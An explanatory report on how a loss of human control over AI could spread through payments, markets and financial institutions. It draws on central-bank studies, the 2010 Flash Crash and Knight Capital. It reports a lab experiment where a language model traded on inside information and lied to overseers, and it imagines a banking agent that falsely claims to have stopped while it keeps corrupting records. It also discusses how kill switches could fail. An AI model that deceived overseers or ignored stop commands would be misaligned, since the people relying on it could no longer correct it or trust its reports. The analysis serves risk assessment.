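# Economic and institutional consequences of a loss of human control over advanced AI

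## What losing control of AI means and what an economy depends on

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot promptly stop or correct them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces this worry back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. It became a practical concern once companies began to sell AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, and banks began to use them. According to Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките*, which is based on a Reuters report, some bank regulators feared by October 2026 that agents outside human control could undermine financial stability. Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and insurance through shocks.

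Researchers and lawmakers have not settled on one definition of losing control of AI, and they disagree mostly about whether the term applies when people can regain control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the leading definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control broadly, as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. Stix and colleagues give the real example of a coding system that wiped an entire production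 database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was a loss of control under the Code's definition but not under the report's, because people regained control easily.

Both definitions are awkward for economic analysis. Counting only cases where control can't be regained would exclude a week-long payments outage, which is the case a central bank could do most about. Counting every program that disobeys instructions would include ordinary software failures. Asking whether people could promptly stop or correct the system includes costly but recoverable cases without including routine faults. The wiped database counts under this test because the damage was done before anyone stopped the system, but it is among the least severe cases.

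Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, separate control from alignment, the property of pursuing the objectives that a system's developers intend. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people can also keep control of a badly aligned one with enough safeguards. Uuk and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system works around or against human oversight, from passive loss, in which people hand over decisions under competitive pressure until nobody can follow or reverse them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains any.

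### Misuse, job losses and falling share prices

Loss of control is different from misuse, job losses or a fall in AI share prices. Each of these can do great economic damage while people still fully control AI systems.

In misuse, an AI system does what a person tells it to do, such as writing a fraudulent message or finding a hole in a bank's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly lists scams and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The practical difference is that in misuse someone can still order the system to stop, and authorities can put pressure on whoever that is, as when police arrest a fraudster or a government bargains with a hostile state. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because loss of control may follow when someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system, a route that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus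 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes. If a thief releases an agent that he cannot recall, misuse becomes loss of control, and the targeted bank may be unable to tell at first which one it faces.

Job losses from AI that works as intended are harder to distinguish from a loss of control, partly because of Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It was published on 22 February as a fictional investor memo from June 2028. It describes US unemployment of 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500 index of large American companies from its October 2026 peak. The firm called this a scenario and not a prediction.

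The chain of events starts when AI agents become good enough to do office work. Companies cut staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. The people who lost their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and cut more staff to protect profits. Office job losses reduce spending disproportionately because the top tenth of earners account for over half of American consumer spending, by Citrini Research's figures. Software companies then default on their loans, the losses reach life insurers, and doubts spread to the $13 trillion mortgage market, where lenders had assumed that borrowers would roughly maintain their incomes for thirty years.

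No one in this story loses control of an AI system. Shopping agents follow their users' preferences, and managers buy the software because it does the work. Insurance regulators tighten their rules, the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) holds an emergency meeting, and politicians argue over a tax on AI computing. A company could switch its agents off, but it would face competitors who had kept theirs. Citrini Research describes each firm's response as rational and the collective result as catastrophic, which makes this a failure of incentives and public policy. One could still call it a loss of control on the wide definition that Chin and colleagues favour, since a society that wants people in work fails to achieve that, but every recession would also count on that reading.

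The post that launched the essay drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it might have helped cause that week's dip in the market. Axios doubted that companies could shed workers so fast, or that Washington would stand by while they did. The second objection is fair because, in the scenario, Washington could still respond. The trading firm Citadel Securities attributed the alarm to ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

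AI share prices can also fall while every AI system is under control, and the cause may be AI that does too little. Daily Sabah's *AI hopes, fears dominate central bankers' meeting in Portugal* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who told central bankers in July 2026 that "if AI underdelivers, it will impact financial stability," just after saying the same of AI that overdelivers. Officials treat the market danger separately from the dangers of the technology itself. Dagens PS's *Centralbankschefen varnar* covers an August 2026 letter to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 countries from Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The letter lists cyber risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) as one threat and high valuations combined with heavy borrowing as another. Central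 Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that in November both the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee pointed to the dangers of an AI bubble. Shares could also fall because people had lost control of an AI system, in which case the fall would be a symptom of that loss.

### Four classes of severity

Losses of control over AI range from a nuisance to human extinction. An economic assessment needs to sort them into four classes, based on what people can still do afterwards.

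- A **contained incident** ends within hours or days and does limited damage. The wiped database is one.
- A **recoverable disruption** stops important markets, payments or services, after which people regain control and rebuild. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, sketch how one might begin: a failure in an AI system that governs the power grid or a telecoms network could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms. Suppose the operators needed a week to get the grid back.
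- In **lasting disempowerment** people survive but permanently lose the power to direct the economy and the state. The shops might be full, yet no ministry, court or voter could change what AI systems produce or for whom.
- **Extinction** leaves no people alive, for instance after an AI system releases an engineered disease that nobody survives.

Stix and colleagues use three degrees instead. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss of control scenarios in them and could put an economic figure on only 12. They use the term "deviations" for events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, an American government threshold for national emergencies that they adjusted for inflation. "Bounded" losses of control exceed that threshold, but people can contain them at great cost. "Strict" ones are permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction. They left out disempowerment because it is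 so uncertain. Leaving it out of a study of money and institutions would remove the most puzzling case, in which an economy still exists but people no longer run it.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and this distinction matters most for finance. He adds that extinction will not always follow when control cannot be regained. The first group covers recoverable disruption and the second covers lasting disempowerment, which can happen suddenly or through gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over economic, cultural and political roles.

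It is tempting to multiply the cost of each class by its probability, add up the results and report one figure for "AI risk". The sum is easy, but the answer is close to useless. The scenarios that Stix and colleagues could price run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, a ratio of more than 18,000 to 1. Take two invented probabilities, a 10% chance of the smallest loss and a 0.1% chance of the largest:

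0.10 × $30 billion + 0.001 × $550 trillion = $3 billion + $550 billion = $553 billion

Neither event would cost anything close to the $553 billion average. Halving the chance of the small event lowers that average by less than 0.3%, but raising the chance of the large event from 0.1% to 0.2% almost doubles it. No available evidence could settle whether that chance is 0.1% or 0.2%, so the average is little more than a guess about the worst case.

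Measuring these losses in dollars is also doubtful. A price measures what living people would give up for something, and extinction leaves nobody to pay or be compensated. National accounts could even show lasting disempowerment as a gain, because output might rise while people lose their say over its use. The quality of the evidence also varies. People can study contained incidents from records and recoverable disruptions from comparable outages, but for extinction and lasting disempowerment they have only models and partial historical parallels. The remedies differ as well. Response plans suit events that people can bring to an end, as Gruetzemacher argues, but only work done beforehand is useful against events they cannot end.

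### What markets, money and institutions rest on

Almost every financial asset is a claim on future output. A share entitles its owner to part of a company's later profits. A government bond is a promise to pay, mostly out of later taxes, and a mortgage is a promise to pay out of later wages. A bank deposit is a debt of the bank, which can repay it largely because its own borrowers repay. All these claims depend on the output being produced and on their holders being able to collect. A long power cut threatens output for a while, whereas lasting human disempowerment could leave the factories running but the holders unable to collect.

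Payment and ownership depend on records that people trust. Most money exists only as entries in banks' books, and ownership of shares and houses also depends on entries in a register. People accept a bank entry as payment because they expect the next person to accept it. An AI system that altered balances, or gave people good reason to suspect that it had, could halt trade without damaging any machines.

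Records in turn depend on law that someone enforces. When a borrower refuses to pay, the lender can go to court, and the court can order the seizure of property. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that many enforcement procedures require a person who bears legal responsibility, and that such a person is hard to find when an algorithm made the decision.

Governments pay for courts, police and registries largely by taxing people who earn and spend. Citrini Research describes the US federal government's revenue base as "essentially a tax on human time". In its scenario, federal receipts run 12% below the official projection because wages have shrunk, just as more households need help.

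Every part of this arrangement depends on people. They earn wages, and their spending gives companies both revenue and a reason to make what people want. They also vote, so a government that neglects them risks losing office. Ordinary crises damage this arrangement but don't destroy it. An economy can recover from a banking collapse or a flood because people still have their skills, still need food and can still replace the government.

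### What financial authorities protect

Central banks, bank supervisors, market regulators and deposit insurers each look after a part of the arrangement. One of their duties concerns the value of money. The European Central Bank, which published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), describes its main task as keeping prices stable and so preserving the purchasing power of the euro. Another is to limit systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads until the whole stops working properly. (Writers on AI often use the phrase for any harm on a very large scale.)

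Cecchetti and colleagues trace systemic risk to five sources in their work for the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system. Banks promise cash at short notice while holding assets that take time to sell. Many institutions own the same assets, so they lose money together. Institutions also owe each other money. Some services have no ready substitute, and borrowing magnifies losses. They think AI can worsen all five, for example when many firms rely on the same few suppliers or on similar models.

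The authorities' tools give banks and markets time to recover. Capital requirements make a bank's owners put up money to absorb losses, so that the bank survives until it earns profits again. Liquidity requirements make it hold assets it can sell quickly, which works only if there are buyers. A circuit breaker halts trading after a steep fall in prices so that traders can check the news and return. A central bank that lends in a panic takes bonds or other assets as security and expects them to be worth something when the panic is over. When it cuts interest rates, it encourages people to borrow against incomes they expect to earn.

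Time helps only if production, jobs and tax revenue recover. In the Citrini Research scenario, that recovery is doubtful even though humans keep control of AI, because unemployment benefits are designed for people who will find work again, and no interest rate can make their skills scarce again. After a permanent loss of control, the economy would not recover at all, or would recover only if the AI systems in charge allowed it.

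Bank supervisors have so far concentrated on disruptions that banks can recover from. After a series of incidents with AI agents in 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators were asking banks how they would stop autonomous systems and whether people still took part in key decisions, according to Vesti.bg, while European supervisors pressed banks to improve their recovery plans. These are sensible preparations for incidents that can be contained, but they do not address a loss of control over AI from which nobody could recover.

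Anyone who has to judge how much weight the danger deserves therefore needs to work through the effects by severity before asking about likelihood, because a probability means little until it is clear what it is a probability of. The questions come in this order:

1. How would a recoverable disruption spread through markets and payments, and how long would repair take?
2. What would it cost to halt or switch off AI systems on which the economy has come to rely?
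3. If people lost control for good, would money keep its value?
4. Would public institutions still serve people?
5. How likely is each class of outcome, and over what period?
6. Do market prices contain any sign that investors expect one?
7. How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?
8. Where does the danger rank beside other threats to economic stability?
9. Which preparations would help in the outcomes that people can survive?

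## Tracing a recoverable disruption through markets and payments

When the European Central Bank (ECB) finished an analysis of cyber risk in November 2026, it knew of no cyber incident that had hit the euro area's banking system as a whole, according to Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026). An account of a recoverable disruption therefore has to combine a hypothetical case with real events that resemble parts of it. The closest are a market crash in 2010 and a broker's losses in 2012, both involving programs far simpler than today's AI.

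### From wrong entries to a stopped market

Suppose several banks and brokers rent AI agents from one supplier to reconcile their books. Reconciling means comparing a firm's records of trades and payments with those of the firms it dealt with, and correcting any differences. One Monday night, after an update, the agents start altering correct entries. A technician at one bank tells its agent to stop. The agent reports that it has stopped but keeps altering entries.

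False reports of this kind have occurred in the laboratory. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, was told both to comply with securities laws and to maximise profits. The model traded illegally on private information it had been given, then lied about the trade to the people overseeing it. This result makes the invented agent plausible, but a bank can't infer from one experiment how often the systems it uses would behave like this.

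On Tuesday morning, checking the totals doesn't reveal the errors, because each wrong entry has a matching wrong entry somewhere else and the books still balance. The first reports come from customers whose money is missing and from pairs of firms that disagree about what one sold the other. From then on, doubt about the records does more harm than the errors, because if one entry in ten thousand is wrong and nobody knows which, a careful manager can't rely on any of them.

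Payments slow down first. Large payments between banks are usually final, so a bank that pays the wrong party can only ask for its money back. Banks that doubt their records therefore hold payments until staff have checked them. But banks rely on the money they receive during the day to fund much of what they send. When a few large banks hold payments, others run short of money, including banks that never dealt with the supplier.

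Trading thins out for a similar reason. A dealer who quotes prices to buyers and sellers has to know what he owns. If he can't tell whether he holds a million shares or owes a million, he stops quoting, or quotes prices so poor that few people will trade. With fewer dealers, each sale pushes the price down further.

Falling prices lead to margin calls. People who trade futures and similar contracts put up a deposit, called margin, and must add to it when prices move against them. The demand usually comes from a clearing house, a firm that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, and it may require payment within the hour. On this Tuesday the demands reach firms whose own incoming payments are stuck. They sell whatever they can, which lowers prices again and leads to more margin calls. The clearing house calculates each demand from its record of who holds what, so a corrupted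 record could lead it to demand money that a firm doesn't owe.

Meanwhile, bank customers see an app that won't load and a balance that looks wrong. Cecchetti and colleagues explain that depositors normally ignore their bank's health because deposit insurance and regulation give them little reason to monitor it. Once they worry, they move their money to whatever they believe is safe, and a run on one bank quickly spreads to others. By Tuesday evening, the banks face withdrawals in addition to their other problems.

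Officials worry about the channels in this story. According to Portfolio, the ECB's analysis describes incidents spreading through operational links, financial exposures and lost confidence, and AI-generated disinformation aimed at a bank's customers could worsen the loss of confidence. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) had warned in July, in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), that incidents passing through payment, clearing and settlement systems could severely disrupt the financial system and undermine public confidence. The ESRB was mainly concerned with attackers who use AI, but a clearing house that can't trust its records faces the same problem whether a criminal or a runaway agent altered them.

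### Why a loan can't repair a record

At this point the central bank lends. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, a lender of last resort funds institutions that are solvent but illiquid, meaning they own more than they owe but can't turn their assets into cash in time.

A bank might own £100 billion of assets and owe its depositors £92 billion. Of those assets, £10 billion is cash, and the rest is mortgages and business loans that it can't sell by tonight. If customers want £15 billion today, the central bank can lend it the missing £5 billion and take some of those loans as security. Customers get their money, the panic fades, and the bank repays the central bank as its own borrowers repay. The loan is enough because the bank's assets are worth more than it owes, and it only needed time to turn them into cash.

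Now suppose that the bank's deposit records may be wrong by up to a tenth in either direction. It owes between £82.8 billion and £101.2 billion. At the lower figure it is very safe, but at the upper figure it is insolvent, because it owes £1.2 billion more than it owns. The central bank can't tell whether it would be lending to a sound bank or a failed one. Even if it lends the £5 billion, the bank doesn't know whom to pay. Money paid to the wrong customers may never be recovered, and the right ones will still be waiting. The security for the loan is also an entry in a register, which the agents may have altered.

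Central bank lending can carry a bank through a software failure, as it did in November 1985 at the Bank of New York, which handled a large share of trading in US government bonds. A fault left the bank paying for incoming bonds but unable to deliver them to buyers and collect the money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it more than $20 billion overnight against its assets, as the Reserve Bank's president, Gerald Corrigan, told Congress the following month. The loan worked because nobody doubted that the bank was sound and because its programmers restored the system within about a day. If the repair had taken longer, the central bank would have had to keep lending until it was finished.

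How long the repair takes depends largely on when the damage began. Staff would have to find the last copy of the records that they trust and re-enter every transaction since. That would be one day's transactions if the agents started on Monday night, but six weeks' worth if they had been altering entries for that long before anyone noticed. After six weeks, people would have bought houses and paid wages with money wrongly credited to them, and some of those cases would end up in court.

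Under international guidance issued in 2016 by committees of central bankers and securities regulators, payment systems and clearing houses should plan to resume critical work within two hours of a disruption and to finish the day's settlement by the end of the day. Two hours is a demanding target after a power cut. If records have been corrupted, restarting that quickly could spread the errors to every firm that had escaped them, and the guidance leaves operators to judge whether resuming would make matters worse.

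### Loss of control in the European study

In their December 2025 study for the ESRB, Cecchetti and colleagues assessed whether eleven existing features of AI create or worsen each of five sources of systemic risk. They linked the difficulty of monitoring AI systems to all five. They linked the small number of suppliers and the similarity of the models that firms use to four each, and the unsettled legal status of AI to only one, the shortage of substitutes for critical services.

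The paper puts loss of human control in a separate group of "potential features", along with complete human reliance on AI, and links loss of control to every source of risk except borrowing.

| Source of systemic risk | How losing control of AI could add to it |
|---|---|
| Debts payable at once, assets slow to sell | AI systems, and no longer people, determine what sets off a run |
| Many institutions exposed to the same risk | People can't see that the exposures are shared |
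| Institutions tied to one another | People can't see the ties |
| Services with no ready substitute | People are less able to develop replacements |
| Borrowing that magnifies losses | No link |

The marks are the judgements of four economists, not measurements. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the grid doesn't show how strong each link is, so a feature with two links could be more dangerous than one with four. The absence of a link to borrowing is also open to question, because in the invented case, firms that traded with borrowed money would be among the first to sell when the margin calls came.

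Cecchetti and colleagues attribute loss of control to AI becoming self-aware. This is too narrow, since an agent can ignore an instruction without being self-aware. But their description of the behaviour is useful, because a bank would have to deal with a system that stops responding to commands or only pretends to respond. In autumn 2025, they treated this as a future possibility. A year later, American bank regulators were asking banks how they would stop an autonomous system.

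Cecchetti and colleagues think existing policy tools are probably sufficient if authorities recalibrate them, though they add that later developments in AI could require an entirely new approach. The tools they list include capital and liquidity requirements, limits on borrowing, trading halts and central bank lending. All of these help with falling prices and cash shortages, but none would help a bank work out which of its records are correct.

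### Whether AI makes crises faster

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will speed up crises. They start from the choice every bank faces when a shock arrives. The bank can stay, by doing nothing or by buying what others sell in a panic, or run, by selling risky assets and withdrawing its money from the market. Staying is best if the shock will pass. If it will grow into a crisis, the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. Each bank therefore watches the others, and they tend to stay or run together.

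AI systems process news and act on it far faster than people. When the systems at different banks all stay in the market, they quickly absorb a shock that the authorities would otherwise have to contain. If they pull out instead, each tries to leave first, and a crisis that once took days or weeks takes minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones, so an official who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that AI had made markets safer.

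Each system in this argument does what its owner wants, so no one has lost control. The argument is still relevant because control includes being able to stop a system promptly, and a faster crisis leaves less time to do that. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that human supervision solves this problem, because people can't effectively oversee a system that works at machine speed, and firms in a competitive market gain an advantage by removing people from the process.

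The argument would be weaker if firms used a wider range of AI models, or used similar models for very different purposes. With more varied systems, some firms would buy while others sold, and the shock would fade. Danielsson and Uthemann think such variety is unlikely because most firms will have to get their AI from a handful of suppliers, and because the systems are trained on similar data and are all designed to make a profit.

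A well-prepared central bank would also help. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a private AI system to consider the central bank's likely response before deciding whether to join a run, so a credible promise of help could stop it from doing so. They suggest lending automatically when market indicators cross set levels, on terms agreed in advance. This could work in a rush for cash, but it could be dangerous when financial records are unreliable, because the indicators that trigger the lending might also be wrong.

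The claim about minutes and hours is based on reasoning about incentives, not measurements. Customers with phones had already shortened bank runs from weeks to hours before AI agents were involved. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and they were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's review. AI may therefore speed up withdrawals less than the comparison suggests. It could have a larger effect in markets where people still decide whether to sell.

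### What happened on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour in the Flash Crash. The staffs of the two American market regulators reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 pm an investment company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

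That instruction was the weak point. Fast automated trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but on balance they bought only about 200. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly anyone new was buying. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while a sale of the same size earlier that year had taken the company more than five hours.

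The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many dealers' systems had paused because prices were moving so violently, and with few real offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. By 3 pm most shares were back near sensible prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below the shares' prices moments earlier.

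People still dispute the cause of the crash. The exchange's operator objected that the company's orders made up less than a tenth of trading while they were being executed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. If investigators needed five years to identify one contributor to a half-hour event among simple programs, officials shouldn't expect to understand a crisis among AI agents while it is happening.

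### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure of Knight Capital, one of the largest American share brokers, is closer to a loss of control. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in an October 2013 order. Before trading began on 1 August 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. When customers' orders reached that server, they triggered code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The code kept sending orders to the market without recording that the customers' orders had already been filled.

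In about 45 minutes, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't identify the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code on those as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within days. It later merged with a competitor.

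The program acted against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they could not promptly stop it. If it had been an AI system, this would have been a contained incident. The selling program in the Flash Crash, by contrast, followed its owner's instruction, and the trouble came from that instruction and from how other programs reacted.

Both cases show that serious financial damage doesn't require intelligence, malice or a goal, and that people under pressure can make a failure worse, as Knight's staff did. Markets recovered quickly because on both days the exchanges knew who had sold what to whom and at what price, so they could decide which trades to cancel, and Knight could add up its losses. That might not be possible in a crisis that made the records themselves unreliable. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that flash crashes have so far had a limited effect on the financial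 system.

These cases are weaker evidence about advanced AI. Neither program could hide what it was doing, look for another route to the market or behave differently once someone intervened. A capable agent might do any of those things. It might also do better, since an agent that understood markets could recognise that a share in a large company is worth more than a cent and refuse to sell at that price. A regulator can't determine from these cases which difference would matter more.

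### Circuit breakers and kill switches

The five-second pause in Chicago was a small circuit breaker, and American regulators relied more heavily on such halts after 2010. Trading in all American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Falling prices triggered these halts four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Cecchetti and colleagues think that authorities may need to use circuit breakers more widely and more often in markets where AI is widespread, probably with the help of AI tools.

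Circuit breakers can make a trading halt more likely, because prices may swing more as they approach the level that triggers one. Traders may also move to another country's market. Circuit breakers respond only to prices, so an agent that altered bank balances overnight would not set one off.

A kill switch stops a program regardless of price movements. European rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has asked whether there should be kill switches for the whole market.

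There is a good case for a market-wide shutdown switch. If fifty firms used the same faulty model, a single authority could act faster than the firms, none of which would want to be the first to stop. But the switch would stop buyers as well as sellers, and on 6 May 2010 prices reached absurd levels partly because so many automated traders withdrew at once. It could also leave firms with half-finished trades, such as a purchase without the sale meant to offset its risk, and firms would have to do without systems they have come to rely on.

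A dependable switch for stopping an agent would have to sit outside it, because an agent that ignores its owner's command to stop may also ignore a regulator's. An exchange or payment system, for example, could refuse every order or payment from the agent. That would block an agent that kept trading, but it would do little about one that altered records inside a bank, because those changes never pass through an exchange. The bank itself would have to cut off that agent's access.

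### How much firms let agents do

The invented disruption requires agents with permission to make changes on their own. British financial firms had rarely given that permission by October 2026, when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in the industry. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that in the more detailed part of the survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Most agents made recommendations, and people decided what to do. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

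These figures suggest that a disruption led by agents was not yet a large danger in Britain, but they describe only the firms that took part in the survey. The 80% is based on 105 firms that answered the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If the 2% has the same base, it represents about two firms. Their size would matter a great deal, because the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly important.

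A person's approval may also provide less protection than it seems to, because someone who approves hundreds of an agent's recommendations a day may stop reading them closely. Cecchetti and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on advice they know comes from AI, even when it conflicts with other information they have and with their own interests.

The survey's figures on suppliers are more worrying than those on autonomy. Outside companies provided 53% of the highly important systems. The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the model supplier relationships. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. A faulty update from a shared supplier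 could therefore reach many firms in the same night, as in the invented case, even if each firm had been careful about autonomy.

In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or deal with one another across firms. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports the Bank's warning that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market swings and shortages of cash. The warning was about where adoption was heading, and the survey a month earlier shows that adoption was still far from that point.

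### What bank incidents in the euro area look like

That same month, the ECB published an article by Weistroffer on AI adoption and one by Wendelborn (2026) on cyber risk, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. In a speech reported in Bentzien's *Vujcic*, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said that a year earlier the dangers from AI had mostly meant inflated share prices. By November 2026 he also counted the fast adoption of AI, possible cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers of critical services. Adoption can also hurt banks through their borrowers. An ECB model of about 4.5 million companies, mentioned by Portfolio, suggests that AI could change the revenues and costs of firms that neither build AI nor make chips for it.

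Portfolio's cyber article reports that about a fifth of major incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 began with an outside provider. Malicious acts caused only a small share, so most incidents came from ordinary faults, such as Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025, which the article also discusses. A bank that prepares only for attackers would miss this more common problem. A runaway agent would also look like an ordinary fault at first.

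According to the article, an agent inside a bank can also cause trouble if it has too much access to internal tools, if people supervise it too loosely or if someone uses malicious instructions to divert it from its task. The more a system does alone, the more it matters what permissions it has, whether people can follow its decisions and when they can stop it. Still, the ECB considers euro area banks' defences good and describes possible dangers without predicting a crisis.

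### How large a severe case could be

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published one of the few estimates of what a long failure of payments would cost. In 2023, it worked with University of Cambridge researchers to model a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payment system that disrupted business around the world, at three levels of severity. They calculated the loss as the difference between projected economic output over five years with and without the attack. The losses ranged from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme, with an average of $3.5 trillion when weighted by the likelihood of each level.

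The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so the average loss is less than 1% of five years' output and the extreme one about 3%. That would be a severe shock, but the world economy could survive it. The $3.5 trillion average also depends heavily on how likely each case is judged to be. It is close to the mildest case because the researchers thought the extreme one much less likely, so someone planning for a severe disruption should also consider the $16 trillion figure.

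Lloyd's modelled a deliberate attack, but shops and employers that can't pay would suffer in much the same way if an AI agent had caused the failure. A runaway agent could cost more than an attacker because nobody can pay it a ransom to stop. It could also cost less, because a bank that can cut off the agent's access may end the disruption sooner than one fighting an intelligent opponent. Knight Capital lost about $0.46 billion in 45 minutes, and the loss in even the mildest Lloyd's case is nearly 5,000 times as large. Most of that gap comes from how many other businesses depend on the failed system and how long they have to wait for it.

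## Counting the cost of halting or switching off AI

People could avoid losses on that scale by stopping a dangerous AI system early, but stopping it also costs money. The amount depends on what they stop and who relies on it.

- A **training pause** stops a developer from building more capable models. The models already on sale keep running, so customers notice little at first. The developer pays for the delay, and its investors and lenders lose money if the delay is long.
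- A **withdrawal** takes away a model that people already use. The developer loses revenue and its customers lose a tool they have built their work around, while rival developers pick up some of the business.
- A **shutdown** turns off computing or networks on a large scale, such as a group of data centres or a country's internet connection. Shops, hospitals and employers lose services even if they have never bought an AI product.

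### How companies pay for the AI build-out

A developer that pauses training can limit its losses by using its chips to serve customers. But a pause could make it harder to repay debt, because companies are borrowing to build data centres and expect to repay the money partly from sales of models that don't exist yet.

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, a small group of technology companies that run vast data centres. The Bank of England estimated that they would issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

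Hyperscalers keep many other obligations off their balance sheets. Typically, a separate company owns a data centre and borrows the money to build it, often from private credit funds, which lend directly to businesses. A hyperscaler then promises to rent the building for years or guarantees part of the debt. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank of England thinks these arrangements make it harder to assess whether companies could meet their future liabilities.

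Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) explains that chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in smaller AI firms, which spend the money on chips or computing from those same investors. If a small firm fails to find enough customers, a chipmaker that invested in it loses both a buyer and its investment.

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England published figures for these debts in November 2026. The Federal Reserve's figures below come from Mint and from Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026), and the Bank's come from Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

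| Debt or commitment | Amount | Central bank |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees and contract commitments of seven large technology companies | Over $2 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| The same companies' leases that have not yet started | Nearly $1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Debt on the same companies' balance sheets | Under $1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Outstanding debt for advanced computing, excluding private credit | Over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
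| Large US banks' exposure to technology firms, data centre developers, financing vehicles and utilities | Nearly $1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments | Over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

Some rows overlap, so adding up the whole table would count some debts twice. The first three rows come to roughly $4 trillion, close to the Bank's total, although the two central banks may not have counted the same companies.

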